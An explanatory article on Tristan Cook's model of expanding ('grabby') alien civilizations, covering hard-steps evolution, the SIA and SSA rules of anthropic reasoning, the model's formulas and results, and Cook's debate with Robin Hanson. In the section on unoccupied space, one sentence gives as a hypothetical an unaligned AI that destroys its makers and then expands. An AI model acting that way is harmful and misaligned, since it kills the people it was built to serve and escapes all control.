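# Tristan Cook on expanding alien civilizations, the long-run future and suffering risks

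## Who is Tristan Cook, and what question did his model take up?

Tristan Cook is the managing director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity. His 2022 mathematical model describes how civilizations arise and spread through the universe. Humanity exists on this planet, at this date, and has seen no other civilizations. Cook used the model to study how much that should tell us about civilizations too far away to see.

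Cook studied mathematics at Warwick and Cambridge, according to the *Team* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He came to CLR in 2021 as a summer research fellow and began the model during the fellowship, supervised by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who has also been CLR's lead researcher. CLR's write-up, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, came out in April 2022. Cook stayed on as a research analyst. His forum profile lists three subjects from those years: grabby aliens, how fast funders of work on AI risk should spend their money, and "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that distant agents who reason alike have grounds to cooperate without communicating.

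He later ran CLR's community-building team, and took over the organisation as managing director when its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down. Clifton (2025) explained his decision in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, published on 31 January 2025. He had come to think that nobody can tell whether work like CLR's lowers or raises total expected suffering. Mia Taylor became interim research director but left that August, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The team page still listed Cook as managing director in November 2026. He had written the model almost three years before he took over. His report on it is in the first person, and he takes responsibility for its errors.

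The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does research, makes grants and builds a community around the worst outcomes that advanced AI might bring. According to its *About us* page, its main ethical concern is reducing involuntary suffering, in animals as well as humans. CLR most wants to prevent suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* page defines them the same way.

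### Hard steps

The puzzle behind the model is a coincidence of dates that the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983. The Earth is about 5 billion years old and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion in all, so intelligent life appeared roughly halfway through the time available. This is puzzling because the pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of stars. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) retrace Carter's answer in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lives, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer than any star lives, the match is no longer surprising, because intelligence never evolves on nearly all planets, and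 the few where it does must produce it before their star gives out. Only on those few is anyone around to compare the dates.

Carter concluded that the path to intelligence contains one or more hard steps, meaning stages expected to take far longer than a planet stays habitable. He proposed one or two, and named the origin of the genetic code as a candidate. Later writers have mostly proposed more. The most popular list has five: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

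The mathematics is short. Suppose a step happens at random, with an average wait of 1,000 billion years. A planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years has about a 0.5% chance of ever seeing it, and a planet that lasts 50 billion years has about a 5% chance. Ten times the time gives ten times the chance. Now add a second step, equally hard, that can only begin once the first is done. Both must fall inside the window and in the right order, which makes the chance about half of 0.5% squared, or 0.00125%, on the short-lived planet, and about 0.12% on the long-lived one. The ratio is now about a hundred. For n hard steps with average waits a₁ to aₙ, and a habitable window of length T,

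P(all n steps completed within T) ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

The waits in the denominator are the same for both planets, so they cancel in the ratio of the two planets' chances, and only Tⁿ matters. Cook makes the same comparison in his report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, where a planet habitable for 50 billion years is about 10ⁿ times as likely to produce intelligent life as a planet habitable for 5 billion. With five hard steps, that is a factor of 100,000. The approximation holds only if the waits are much longer than 50 billion years, and easier steps shrink the advantage. Under the power law, success also tends to come late in a planet's habitable period. With n = 5, half of the planets that produce intelligent life do so in the last 13% of that period.

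On the rare planets where every hard step succeeds, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty. The average gap between them is about T/(n + 1), and the same gap remains after the last step, so the length of a gap can be used to estimate n. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) applies this to the Earth. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, led the work, and his co-authors were Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. They take a total window of 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion of these remain before the planet becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which implies 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, which implies 12.5. They choose 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range, which reflects how little two data points can establish.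 The same mathematics is better tested in medicine, where it describes how a cell collects the six or seven rare mutations that typically cause a human cancer.

Mills and colleagues question whether the theory is right for life on Earth. They grant that the five popular candidates for hard steps are spaced about as evenly as it predicts, with gaps that differ by a factor of two or three, but they dispute that the steps were improbable. A step may look unique for other reasons, and its date may depend on when the planet became fit for it. In their alternative, there are no hard steps. Windows of habitability opened one after another on the Earth's surface, and humans arrived roughly when conditions first allowed. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable rival and do not claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, the factor of 10ⁿ disappears, and so does most of the puzzle that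 follows.

### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of around two thousand, and only about 8% of the gas between the stars has turned into stars. If red dwarfs, which are small, dim, long-lived stars, can keep planets habitable for hundreds of billions of years, then under the power law nearly all of the universe's intelligent civilizations (those at least as technologically advanced as ours) would arise on those planets, and nearly all of these would arise far in the future. Since the universe is only 13.8 billion years old, we would be among the very first.

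How early we are depends on n and on the maximum habitable duration, L_max, which is the longest time that any planet can support life. Hanson and colleagues add up the expected arrivals over all dates of star formation and calculate what fraction comes before today. With six hard steps and an L_max of only 10 billion years, the fraction is at most 10.6%. With three steps and 15 billion years, it is under 10%. Once L_max passes a trillion years, it falls below 1% for any n above 1.5. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that more than 99% of advanced life appears after today unless n is below 3 and L_max is below 50 billion years. This goes further than the paper's own figures for short-lived planets, but the conclusion is robust for long-lived ones.

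Humanity would look less early if red dwarfs had no habitable planets. There are reasons to doubt that they do, since such planets would orbit close to the star, tend to keep one face turned toward it, and suffer flares that could strip away an atmosphere. Hanson and colleagues reply that humanity still looks early even if the odds strongly favor heavier stars, so one has to rule out small stars almost entirely. The usual reasons for ruling them out assume that advanced life must follow something like the Earth's path. Ocean worlds, which may be common, would avoid most of these problems. This seems a fair reason not to dismiss red dwarfs outright, though it isn't evidence that anything lives there.

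Their explanation is a deadline. Suppose that some intelligent civilizations become "grabby", meaning that they expand at a sizeable fraction of light speed, visibly change the space they hold, and stop new civilizations from arising in it. They eventually fill the universe, so the many latecomers that the power law predicts never arrive, because the places where they would have evolved are already taken. Among the civilizations that do arise, appearing 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is not unusual.

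The resulting model has three unknowns, and Hanson and colleagues fit each to something we can observe. They use Earth's history to estimate the power n, and humanity's own date to estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations are born. We might become grabby within about ten million years, so they treat today as a sample of the dates at which such civilizations start, and they argue that this holds even if our descendants never expand. They infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky. Slow expanders would show up as large altered patches among the galaxies, whereas a civilization moving at close to light speed arrives soon after its own light, so few observers would see it coming.

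Hanson and colleagues estimate from these inputs that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The "quiet aliens" of the title are civilizations that never expand. We should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in ten thousand civilizations become grabby. Hanson and colleagues find that number depressing because it would apply to us too.

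Nobody has observed a grabby civilization. Much of the case that they exist is that they would explain why we are early, so that case depends heavily on whether being early needs an explanation.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

That depends on how one treats one's own existence as evidence. There are two standard rules for this, and Cook takes both from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a short explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cook describes them as different ways of weighting possible worlds.

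Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, so you weight each possible world in proportion to the number of observers in it who are in exactly your position. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen group, called the reference class, so you weight each world by the fraction of its reference class that is in your position.

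In a simple example, two possible worlds seem equally likely at the outset, and every civilization has the same population. The small world only ever produces 10 intelligent civilizations, all at about the present date and around stars like the Sun. The large world produces 1,000, of which 100 arise at about the present date around such stars and 900 much later around red dwarfs. We live at the present date, near a star like the Sun. Under SIA, each world is weighted by the number of civilizations in our position, 10 against 100, so the large world is ten times as likely, with a probability of about 91%. Under SSA, with all intelligent civilizations as the reference class, each world is weighted by the share of civilizations in our position, 10 out of 10 against 100 out of 1,000, so the small world has the 91% probability instead.

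Both rules have well-known problems. Followers of SIA favor whichever theory implies more people, almost regardless of the astronomical evidence, which is known as the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. SSA has the opposite bias, towards worlds with few observers still to come, and its conclusion can depend on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only civilizations around stars like the Sun, the shares in the example become 10 out of 10 and 100 out of 100, and the odds stay even. The odds also stay even with what Cook calls the minimal reference class, which includes only observers whose experience is identical to yours. With either class, the 900 latecomers don't affect the odds, and humanity is not early in a way that needs explaining.

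In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) try to make that choice matter less. They multiply the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person out of the whole population. In the example, this gives the same answer as SSA with the wide class. They argue that the class makes no difference to substantive conclusions as long as it is large enough for the question, but they offer only intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory for later. The "large enough" condition matters here because the puzzle of earliness depends on whether to count the latecomers.

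Cook prefers anthropic decision theory to either rule. Under this approach, one chooses the policy that would be best for all of one's copies together, without assigning probabilities to which copy one is. If forced to choose among the traditional options, he would take SSA with the minimal class first, SIA second, and SSA with any wider class last. Hanson's argument depends on the last of these. Hanson's paper does not name SSA, but it treats humanity as equally likely to hold any rank in the order of arrival, and Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk identifies this as SSA with intelligent civilizations as the reference class.

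To add the deadline to the example, we can assume that grabby civilizations fill the large world soon after the present date, so the 900 latecomers never arise.

| World | Intelligent civilizations that ever arise | Number arising at about the present date | Weight under SIA | Weight under SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Large | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Large, filled by grabby civilizations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

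Under SIA the deadline makes no difference, since the number of civilizations in our position is the same with or without it. Under SSA it raises the weight of the large world tenfold, which is the core of Hanson's argument. But the small world, which has no grabby civilizations, also has a weight of 1. Cook came to disagree with Hanson on this point when he rebuilt the argument with a full range of possible worlds.

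## How does the model calculate where civilizations arise and spread?

Cook's model describes each possible world with eight numbers. Four describe how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve, two describe which planets can support it and from what date, and two describe how civilizations expand. Cook puts these numbers into a few formulas to calculate the rate at which civilizations arise, the share of space that grabby civilizations hold at each date, and the number of civilizations in our position. He draws sets of numbers at random from his priors, the probabilities he assigns before considering the evidence, and then weights each set by how well it accounts for our position.

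All the counts are averages for a volume the size of today's observable universe. The whole universe is much larger and may be infinite, so it contains many such volumes. If the average is one civilization per volume, about 37% of the volumes have none.

### The eight unknowns

| Symbol | Quantity | Prior | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Number of hard steps | Geometric, in three versions, at most 20 | 0, 1 or 3 |
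| h | Typical expected wait for a hard step | Geometric mean of n waits, each log-uniform from 1 to 10²⁰ billion years | About 10¹⁰ billion years |
| d | Total delay from easier steps | Log-uniform from 0.1 to 4.5 billion years | 0.7 billion years |
| w | Chance of passing every one-chance step | 10 to the power −Exp(2) | 4% |
| L_max | Maximum habitable duration | 5 billion years plus 10 to the power Exp(0.7), at most 20,000 billion | About 8 billion years |
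| u | Habitability of the early universe relative to today | Log-uniform from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.99 | 10⁻⁵ |
| f_GC | Fraction of intelligent civilizations that become grabby | 10 to the power −Exp(0.4), at least 1% | 53% |
| v | Speed of expansion | 10 to the power −Exp(0.43), at least 1% of light speed | Half of light speed |

A log-uniform prior gives every power of ten in its range the same probability. Exp(m) is an exponential distribution, and m must be its mean, because otherwise the median speed would not be the 0.5c that Cook states, where c is the speed of light.

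Life can attempt some steps repeatedly until it succeeds. The easier of these steps go into the delay d and together take at most the 4.5 billion years that life on Earth needed. The rest are the n hard steps. Other steps, such as a planet forming with the right initial conditions, have only one chance to succeed, and these go into w.

The prior on hardness is extremely wide and centred on 10¹⁰ billion years, which one caption in Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk misprints as 1 billion. At this central difficulty, the number of planets that complete every hard step depends heavily on n, the number of steps. The observable universe has about 10¹⁹ rocky planets around stars broadly like the Sun. If there is one hard step, about 5 billion of those planets would complete it within 5 billion years. About one planet would complete two steps in that time, and the expected number completing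 three is about one five-billionth of a planet.

Cook therefore runs all his calculations with three priors on n. The prior that is bullish about aliens gives a 70% chance that there are no hard steps, the balanced one 35% and the bearish one 20%. He chose the balanced prior so that the median is about one intelligent civilization per observable-universe volume, before any are lost to grabby neighbours. That roughly matches an earlier estimate by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who combined the scientific uncertainties about alien life.

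Hanson complains about this tuning in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, his reply of July 2022. He adds that the priors rule out very slow expansion and worlds where very many civilizations stay quiet for each one that expands. The 1% floor on f_GC does exclude worlds where only one civilization in ten thousand expands, which Hanson's own paper considered. Cook concedes part of the general point, writing in the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk post on the Effective Altruism Forum that many of his priors are not well founded. He later called his prior on n naive because it ignored what biologists can say about how difficult particular steps were. In his defence, he says the main conclusions roughly hold when he spreads probability evenly over the range of n and log-uniformly over the other ranges.

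### The rate at which civilizations arise

The arrival rate α(t) is the number of intelligent civilizations that appear per billion years at date t, in one observable-universe volume, if none of them ever gets in another's way:

α(t) = w × γ(t) × T × ∫ f(t − b) × ρ(b) × [1 − H(t − b)] db.

The integral runs over the dates b at which planets formed, going back at most L_max before t. A planet formed at date b has age t − b at date t. The factor ρ(b) is the share of habitable stars that form at date b, 1 − H(t − b) is the fraction of planets that stay habitable to age t − b, and f(t − b) is the probability per unit of time that a planet completes its last step at that age. Integrating their product over these dates gives a rate per planet.

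Cook calculates f by combining the delay with a gamma distribution, which describes the total time taken by n steps, each with the same expected wait h. The real waits would differ, but only their product matters for truly hard steps, so one typical value can be used for all of them. When h is long, f rises as the planet's age to the power n − 1, which is the power law of hard steps.

The three factors in front turn the rate per planet into a number of civilizations. The first, T, is the number of rocky planets. Cook sets it at 5 × 10¹⁸ times the square root of L_max in billions of years, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁹ planets if none stays habitable beyond 10 billion years and about 7 × 10²⁰ if some last for 20,000 billion. He chose T and H together so that a higher L_max adds long-lived planets without removing any that resemble Earth. The factor γ(t) rises from u at the Big Bang to about 1 today,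 because gamma-ray bursts may have sterilized planets in the early universe. The third factor is the chance w, which multiplies the whole expression.

The model may count the effect of those bursts on the early universe twice. Cook takes the shape of ρ from Hanson and colleagues, with a peak 12 billion years after the Big Bang. Star formation in general peaked at around 4 billion years, but they moved the peak later because explosions made many early stars unsuitable for life. Cook then applies γ, which also accounts for the bursts.

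Hanson and colleagues write almost the same integral, but they scale it to add up to 1, so it describes only when civilizations arrive, not how many. For their full model, they replace it with a simple power of time and fit the overall rate to humanity's date. Cook calculates the number of civilizations from assumptions about planets and biology, and that number can be so small that we are almost certainly alone.

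Cook's model simplifies by giving every planet in a given world the same number of hard steps. The astrophysicist David Kipping criticized this assumption in Hanson's model, and Hanson answers in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that step difficulties vary so widely that one number of steps would probably be far more common than any other. Cook's model also uses L_max to set both whether planets of small stars are habitable and for how long, so it can't include a red dwarf planet that supports life for only as long as Earth does. One forum commenter pointed out that small stars may also offer less living space and energy, which would offset some of the advantage of their long lives. Cook agreed that future models should include this.

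He also leaves out panspermia, the spread of life from one planet to another, and treats the origins of civilizations as independent. If microbes travel between stars, neighbouring planets can share a head start, and civilizations would arise in clusters.

### How far one civilization gets

A grabby civilization that starts at date b and expands in all directions at speed v has, by date t, reached the volume

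V(b, t, v) = (4π/3) × (∫ v / a(t′) dt′)³,

where the integral runs from b to t. It is the volume of a sphere, with a correction for the expansion of the universe. The scale factor a(t′) is the size of the universe at date t′ relative to today. Dividing by it converts each leg of the journey into the distance that the same stretch of space spans now. The speed v stays constant relative to nearby matter. A thrown object would gradually lose speed in an expanding universe, but a civilization that keeps stopping to build and launch new ships doesn't.

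Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, a civilization gains less and less ground as it travels, and there is a limit to how far it can spread. Cook finds that a civilization travelling at any speed stops growing by about 150 billion years, after which travel is possible only within groups of galaxies held together by gravity. Our future light cone, the region that a light-speed signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach, contains about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. The volume reached grows with the cube of speed, so a civilization moving at 0.5c would reach an eighth of that.

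Hanson and colleagues use a simpler history of the universe's expansion, in which a(t) grows as t to the power 2/3 and a civilization can spread without limit. Arrivals in their model also keep rising with time, so grabby civilizations always fill the universe. In Cook's model, grabby civilizations may be too rare and start too late to fill it. For most combinations of n and h, with the other numbers fixed, they fill either nearly all of space or almost none.

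### The share of space still unoccupied

To get from one civilization to all of them, Cook uses a formula for g(t), the average share of space that no grabby civilization has reached by date t:

g(t) = exp(−∫ f_GC × α(b) × V(b, t) db).

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, took this calculation from the theory of how bubbles of a new phase grow and merge in the early universe. A grabby civilization that started at date b has reached a randomly chosen point in space by date t if it started within the volume V(b, t) around that point. Integrating over all earlier dates gives the expected number of such starts. If the starts are random and independent, the probability that there were none is e to the minus that number. An expected number of 0.25 leaves 78% of space free, and an expected number of 3 leaves 5%.

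The product f_GC × α(b) is the rate at which grabby civilizations start. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord build their rate the same way, multiplying the rate of civilizations at our stage by the chance that one expands. Cook assumes that this chance is the same for every civilization and that the change to a grabby civilization happens almost at once by astronomical standards. A civilization can die out and still give rise to a grabby one, as in Cook's example of an unaligned AI that destroys its makers and then expands.

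Hanson objects in his postscript to the July reply that real civilizations block one another, so their locations are not independent, although he doubts that the error is large. Olson's derivation already accounts for this when calculating the average occupied share. The formula includes civilizations that would have started inside occupied space and so never existed, but they add nothing to the occupied total because they would expand at the same speed as the civilization around them and never get outside its space.

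The formula loses information about individual civilizations. Hanson and colleagues scatter 100 million candidate origins at random through a simulated box, go through them from earliest to latest, and delete any that an earlier survivor would already have reached. This produces civilizations of many sizes, with later ones confined to the gaps between earlier ones. Cook calculates only an approximate expected size for each starting date, so two civilizations that start together get the same volume even if one has much closer neighbours. Both methods spread origins evenly through space and don't account for the clustering of galaxies.

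Olson's argument about phantoms also works only if every civilization expands at the same speed, since a fast phantom could break out of a slower civilization. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson defends a common speed by arguing that most expanders will run into similar practical limits of technology. His 2014 paper gives equations for mixed speeds, which Cook does not use, and finds that fast expanders tend to dominate even when they are much rarer. A single speed is therefore a tolerable approximation, though I'd say less so for what is visible in the sky, where a few slow expanders could stand out.

 

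### Counting civilizations in our position

Cook defines our position by three facts. We arose 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old, which will stay habitable for about another billion. The number of civilizations in that position is proportional to

w × γ(now) × f(4.5 billion years) × g(now).

The first three factors give the number of civilizations that would arise without interference, and g removes those that grabby civilizations prevent from arising. L_max affects the resulting count only through g, because the number of Earth-like planets does not depend on L_max.

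If life develops more easily, this count rises because more civilizations like ours can arise, but it also falls because more early expanders leave less room for them. If only w varies, the count is proportional to x × e⁻ˣ, where x is the expected number of grabby civilizations that have reached a random point by now. The count peaks at x = 1.

| Ease of life, relative to the peak | Share of space still free | Civilizations like ours, relative to the peak |
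|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 25% |
| 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

The count falls by a factor of four if life is ten times harder than at the peak, and by a factor of about 800 if it is ten times easier. Cook calls the region around the peak the "sweet spot", and in his plots it lies right beside the region where no civilization like ours can exist. A lower f_GC always raises the count, since it leaves more room with no offsetting loss.

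Cook calculates g in two ways, depending on what we take ourselves to have observed. In the stronger version of the evidence, we see no grabby civilizations, so no light from one has reached us, and he uses the speed of light in place of v. In the weaker version, we know only that we are not inside one, and he uses v. The difference is large at low expansion speeds. If grabby civilizations hold 10% of space, their light has reached 57% of space if they expand at 0.5c, but about 13% if they expand at 0.9c.

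Cook leans towards the stronger version of the evidence. He cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. A civilization could change a galaxy a good deal without using that much. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread with a much fainter signature, which would make an empty-looking sky weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. The weaker version allows for that possibility. The stronger version immediately rules out the 16% of the bearish prior, 26% of the balanced one and 44% of the bullish one in which light from grabby civilizations would already fill all of space.

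To apply the self-indication assumption (SIA), Cook needs only the number of civilizations in our position. For the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all intelligent civilizations as the reference class, he also needs the total number that ever arise, which he gets by adding up α(t) × g(t) over all dates. Grabby civilizations limit that total. In one of his examples, where every civilization expands at light speed, it never exceeds about a million in a volume the size of the observable universe, however easy it is for life to develop.

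### A world that fits the evidence well

From a million random draws, Cook picks the world with the highest likelihood, meaning the one that best accounts for our position. The same world has the highest likelihood under both SIA and SSA with that reference class. It has five hard steps, with an average wait of 75 billion years each, which is far below the centre of the prior. It also has 1.5 billion years of delay. In this world, red dwarfs have no habitable planets, and about 0.3% of the rocky planets around stars like the Sun are potentially habitable. Intelligent civilizations can't arise until about 8 billion years after the Big Bang.

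About 2.5% of intelligent civilizations become grabby. The model gives around 7,000 grabby civilizations per observable-universe volume, which implies some 280,000 intelligent ones. Nearly all the grabby ones start between 10 and 18 billion years after the Big Bang, so humanity's arrival time is not unusual. They expand at 0.8c and already hold about 22% of space, and their light has reached about 35% of it.

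If humanity became grabby in this world, it could expect to get about 0.1% of its future light cone. If it expanded at the same speed with no neighbours, it would get about half. Its 0.1% share would still almost certainly include the whole Laniakea Supercluster, the group of at least 100,000 galaxies that includes ours, but 62% of grabby civilizations would end up larger than humanity's.

A world's probability depends on its prior as well as its likelihood, and once both are counted, SSA favours worlds where we are alone. Observations from Earth won't soon show whether we are. If no grabby civilization is visible already, the chance that light from one arrives in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million. The median wait for a first sighting is about 1.5 billion years, somewhat longer than Earth is likely to remain habitable.

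## Does the model predict other expanding civilizations in our future?

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it almost certainly does. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it probably doesn't. Both rules start from the same priors and the same evidence, and both count the civilizations in our position, but SSA, with all intelligent civilizations as the reference class, divides that count by the number that ever arise. Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives these chances that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no grabby civilizations:

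| Rule | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, all intelligent civilizations | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, also counting observers inside grabby civilizations | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The division in SSA matters most where life is rare. If every planet's chance of producing intelligent life falls by a factor of a thousand, a world's weight under SIA falls by the same factor. Under SSA the numerator and denominator both fall by that factor and the weight stays the same, so worlds where we are alone keep their prior probability while crowded worlds lose some of theirs. The balanced prior puts about half its probability on worlds that average fewer than one civilization per observable-universe volume, and 26% on worlds that light from grabby civilizations would already have filled. Removing the second group raises the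 first group's share to roughly two-thirds, and the weighting by typicality accounts for the rest of the increase.

SIA also lowers the estimate of f_GC, the fraction of civilizations that become grabby. The posterior is proportional to the prior divided by f_GC, because fewer grabby civilizations leave more room for civilizations like ours. Katja Grace described this in 2010 as the "SIA Doomsday" argument. It implies that humanity will probably not become grabby, in which case other civilizations will take most of the space we could have reached. Even under SIA, the chance that a grabby civilization reaches us or comes into view within 1,000 years is negligible, unless its light has already reached us unnoticed.

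### How much depends on long-lived planets

SIA and SSA both favor a low L_max, the maximum time a planet stays habitable. L_max hardly affects the answer under SIA but affects it greatly under SSA. Without long-lived habitable planets, we look fairly typical even if no grabby civilizations prevent later ones from appearing.

Cook concludes from this, in the report's summary, that anyone who uses SSA and is certain that planets around longer-lived stars can support advanced life should expect grabby civilizations in our future light cone. An appendix gives weaker support. Cook uses uniform priors there, log-uniform for most of the unknowns, and sets L_max to at least 30 billion years. The chance that we are alone is then 59% if our evidence is that we see no grabby civilizations, and 40% if it is only that we are not inside one. Cook favors the first version, on which we are still more likely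 to be alone than not. In *All of Tristan Cook's Comments + Replies*, on LessWrong, Cook gives lower figures that do support the summary, about 30% or about 10% depending on how long the planets last. Certainty about long-lived planets therefore lowers the chance that we are alone, but whether it falls below 50% depends on the other priors and on how long the planets are assumed to last.

Another test keeps the balanced prior and changes only L_max, giving it a median of 500 billion years and a 0.3% chance of being below 10 billion years. SSA raises that chance to 55% and gives a 58% chance that we are alone. This is a very large update from the single fact that we live on a planet like Earth, and Hanson and Cook disagree about what it means.

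### The exchange with Hanson

Cook accuses Hanson and colleagues of using two reference classes in one argument. They estimate the number of hard steps, n, from the timing of life on Earth, which treats us as typical of observers on planets that last about as long as Earth. On a planet with 5.5 billion habitable years, arriving after 4.5 billion is most typical if n is about 5. They then say humanity is early compared with all intelligent civilizations, including those on planets that last trillions of years.

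Cook argues that using either class consistently weakens the puzzle. With the narrow class, n can be large, but we are not especially early, because star formation ends and all life on Earth-like planets appears within about the next 50 billion years. With the wide class, n and L_max are unlikely to both be large. Cook's example has equal numbers of planets that last 5 billion and 100 billion years, and no grabby civilizations. About 5% of civilizations arise on the short-lived planets if there is one hard step, compared with about one in three million if there are five. Finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is therefore strong evidence against five steps. If every n from 1 upwards is equally likely beforehand, the probability of n = 1 rises to about 91%. An estimate based on Earth's timeline alone omits this evidence.

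Hanson's reply, *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, accepts the calculation but says that it repeats his own point. Without a deadline, one has to give up either a large n or a large L_max, and his paper had offered grabby civilizations as a third way out. He also objects that Cook's main priors make the first two ways out too easy. They favor few hard steps and a low L_max, although Hanson gives the median lifetime of actual planets as 5,000 billion years. An analysis that nearly excludes large values of both can't show that they are incompatible. (How long a planet lasts does not settle how long it can support life, of course, and that is the disputed part.)

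The wider prior on L_max does not persuade him either. About 60% of the resulting posterior is on worlds with fewer than one grabby civilization per observable-universe volume, which is how Hanson interprets "alone". Civilizations that rare can't create a deadline.

Hanson separates two reasons why living on a planet like Earth favors a low L_max. The weaker is that a higher L_max adds more planets unlike ours, so each hundredfold increase makes us ten times less likely to live on a planet like Earth. The stronger is the power law of hard steps. With only two steps, a planet that lasts 4,000 times longer is 16 million times as likely to produce a civilization (Hanson writes eight million). He says a deadline cancels the stronger effect, because the extra time on long-lived planets comes after the deadline.

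In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Tristan Cook's Comments + Replies*), Cook stands by the charge of mixed classes. He grants that biology gives other reasons to expect more than three hard steps, but argues that the deadline cancels only part of the power-law effect. If planets have been habitable since 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 billion, a long-lived planet still gets 15 billion years, three times as long as one like Earth, and is about 3ⁿ times as likely to produce a civilization. Even a deadline a billion years from now would leave a factor of about 2ⁿ.

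He supports this with a toy model in which every civilization becomes grabby and no more arise after 20 billion years if at least 5,000 exist by then. The likelihood is the probability density for life like ours finishing its steps after 4 billion years, divided by the expected number of civilizations. With seven hard steps and an average wait of 1,000 billion years for each, his formulas give:

| L_max, in billions of years | Expected civilizations | Likelihood, up to a shared constant |
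|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10 | 31 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 1,000, with the deadline | 5,300 | 1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 1,000, if the deadline is removed | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻³⁷ |

Cook quotes 10⁻²⁰ for an L_max of 10, but that figure fits an L_max of 5. The short-lived world still does better than the one with the deadline, but by a factor of about 170 instead of the 10,000 his figures imply. In an example from his full model, with five hard steps, an L_max of 5 billion years does better than one of 10,000 billion years by a factor of about 2,000.

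The last row of the table supports Hanson's explanation. The deadline makes the long-lived world more than a trillion times as likely to produce our observations. Cook calls this effect "weak", which is misleading because it is weak only compared with the effect of having no long-lived habitable planets at all. In the toy case, someone would favor Hanson's explanation only if they initially thought an L_max of 1,000 was more than about 170 times as probable as an L_max of 10. Cook adds that the deadline operates in only a small part of the space of possible worlds, since there must be enough grabby civilizations to stop the latecomers but not so many that they stop us.

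### Should being typical count as evidence?

The exchange assumes that we should expect to be typical of intelligent civilizations. While he was still building the model, Cook compared Hanson's argument to the Doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that there are probably not many more people to come. In both arguments, a future with many observers is less likely because it would make us unusually early.

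Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that SSA applies to observers, so a civilization with ten times as many people should count ten times as much. Cook agreed and suggested narrowing the description of our position with a further fact, such as how long ago computers were invented. Byrnes then asked why we couldn't equally take the age of the universe as given, which would leave no earliness to explain. Cook replied that the extra facts narrow only the numerator, those who share our position, and leave the reference class in the denominator unchanged. This is consistent, but it gives no independent reason for choosing that reference class.

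Another commenter objected that grabby civilizations would make us atypical in a different way. They would control far more resources than we do and could support vastly more observers, so a random observer should expect to live inside one. The last row of the first table uses a reference class that includes these observers, which makes being alone slightly more likely. Hanson's argument therefore works only if the reference class includes latecomers on red dwarf planets but excludes the inhabitants of grabby civilizations.

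### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Cook would rather not choose a reference class. In a February 2023 addition to his running thread, *Tristan Cook's Quick takes* (Cook, 2021), he recommends choosing one policy for all of one's copies, as in Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT).

Suppose, for example, that two worlds are equally likely. The small one has 10 civilizations in our position, and the large one has 100, plus 900 latecomers. Each civilization in our position can take a bet that wins 1 unit in the large world and loses 50 in the small one. If they all take it, they gain a total of 100 units in the large world or lose 500 in the small one, so the best policy is to refuse. They should accept only if each would lose less than 10 units in the small world.

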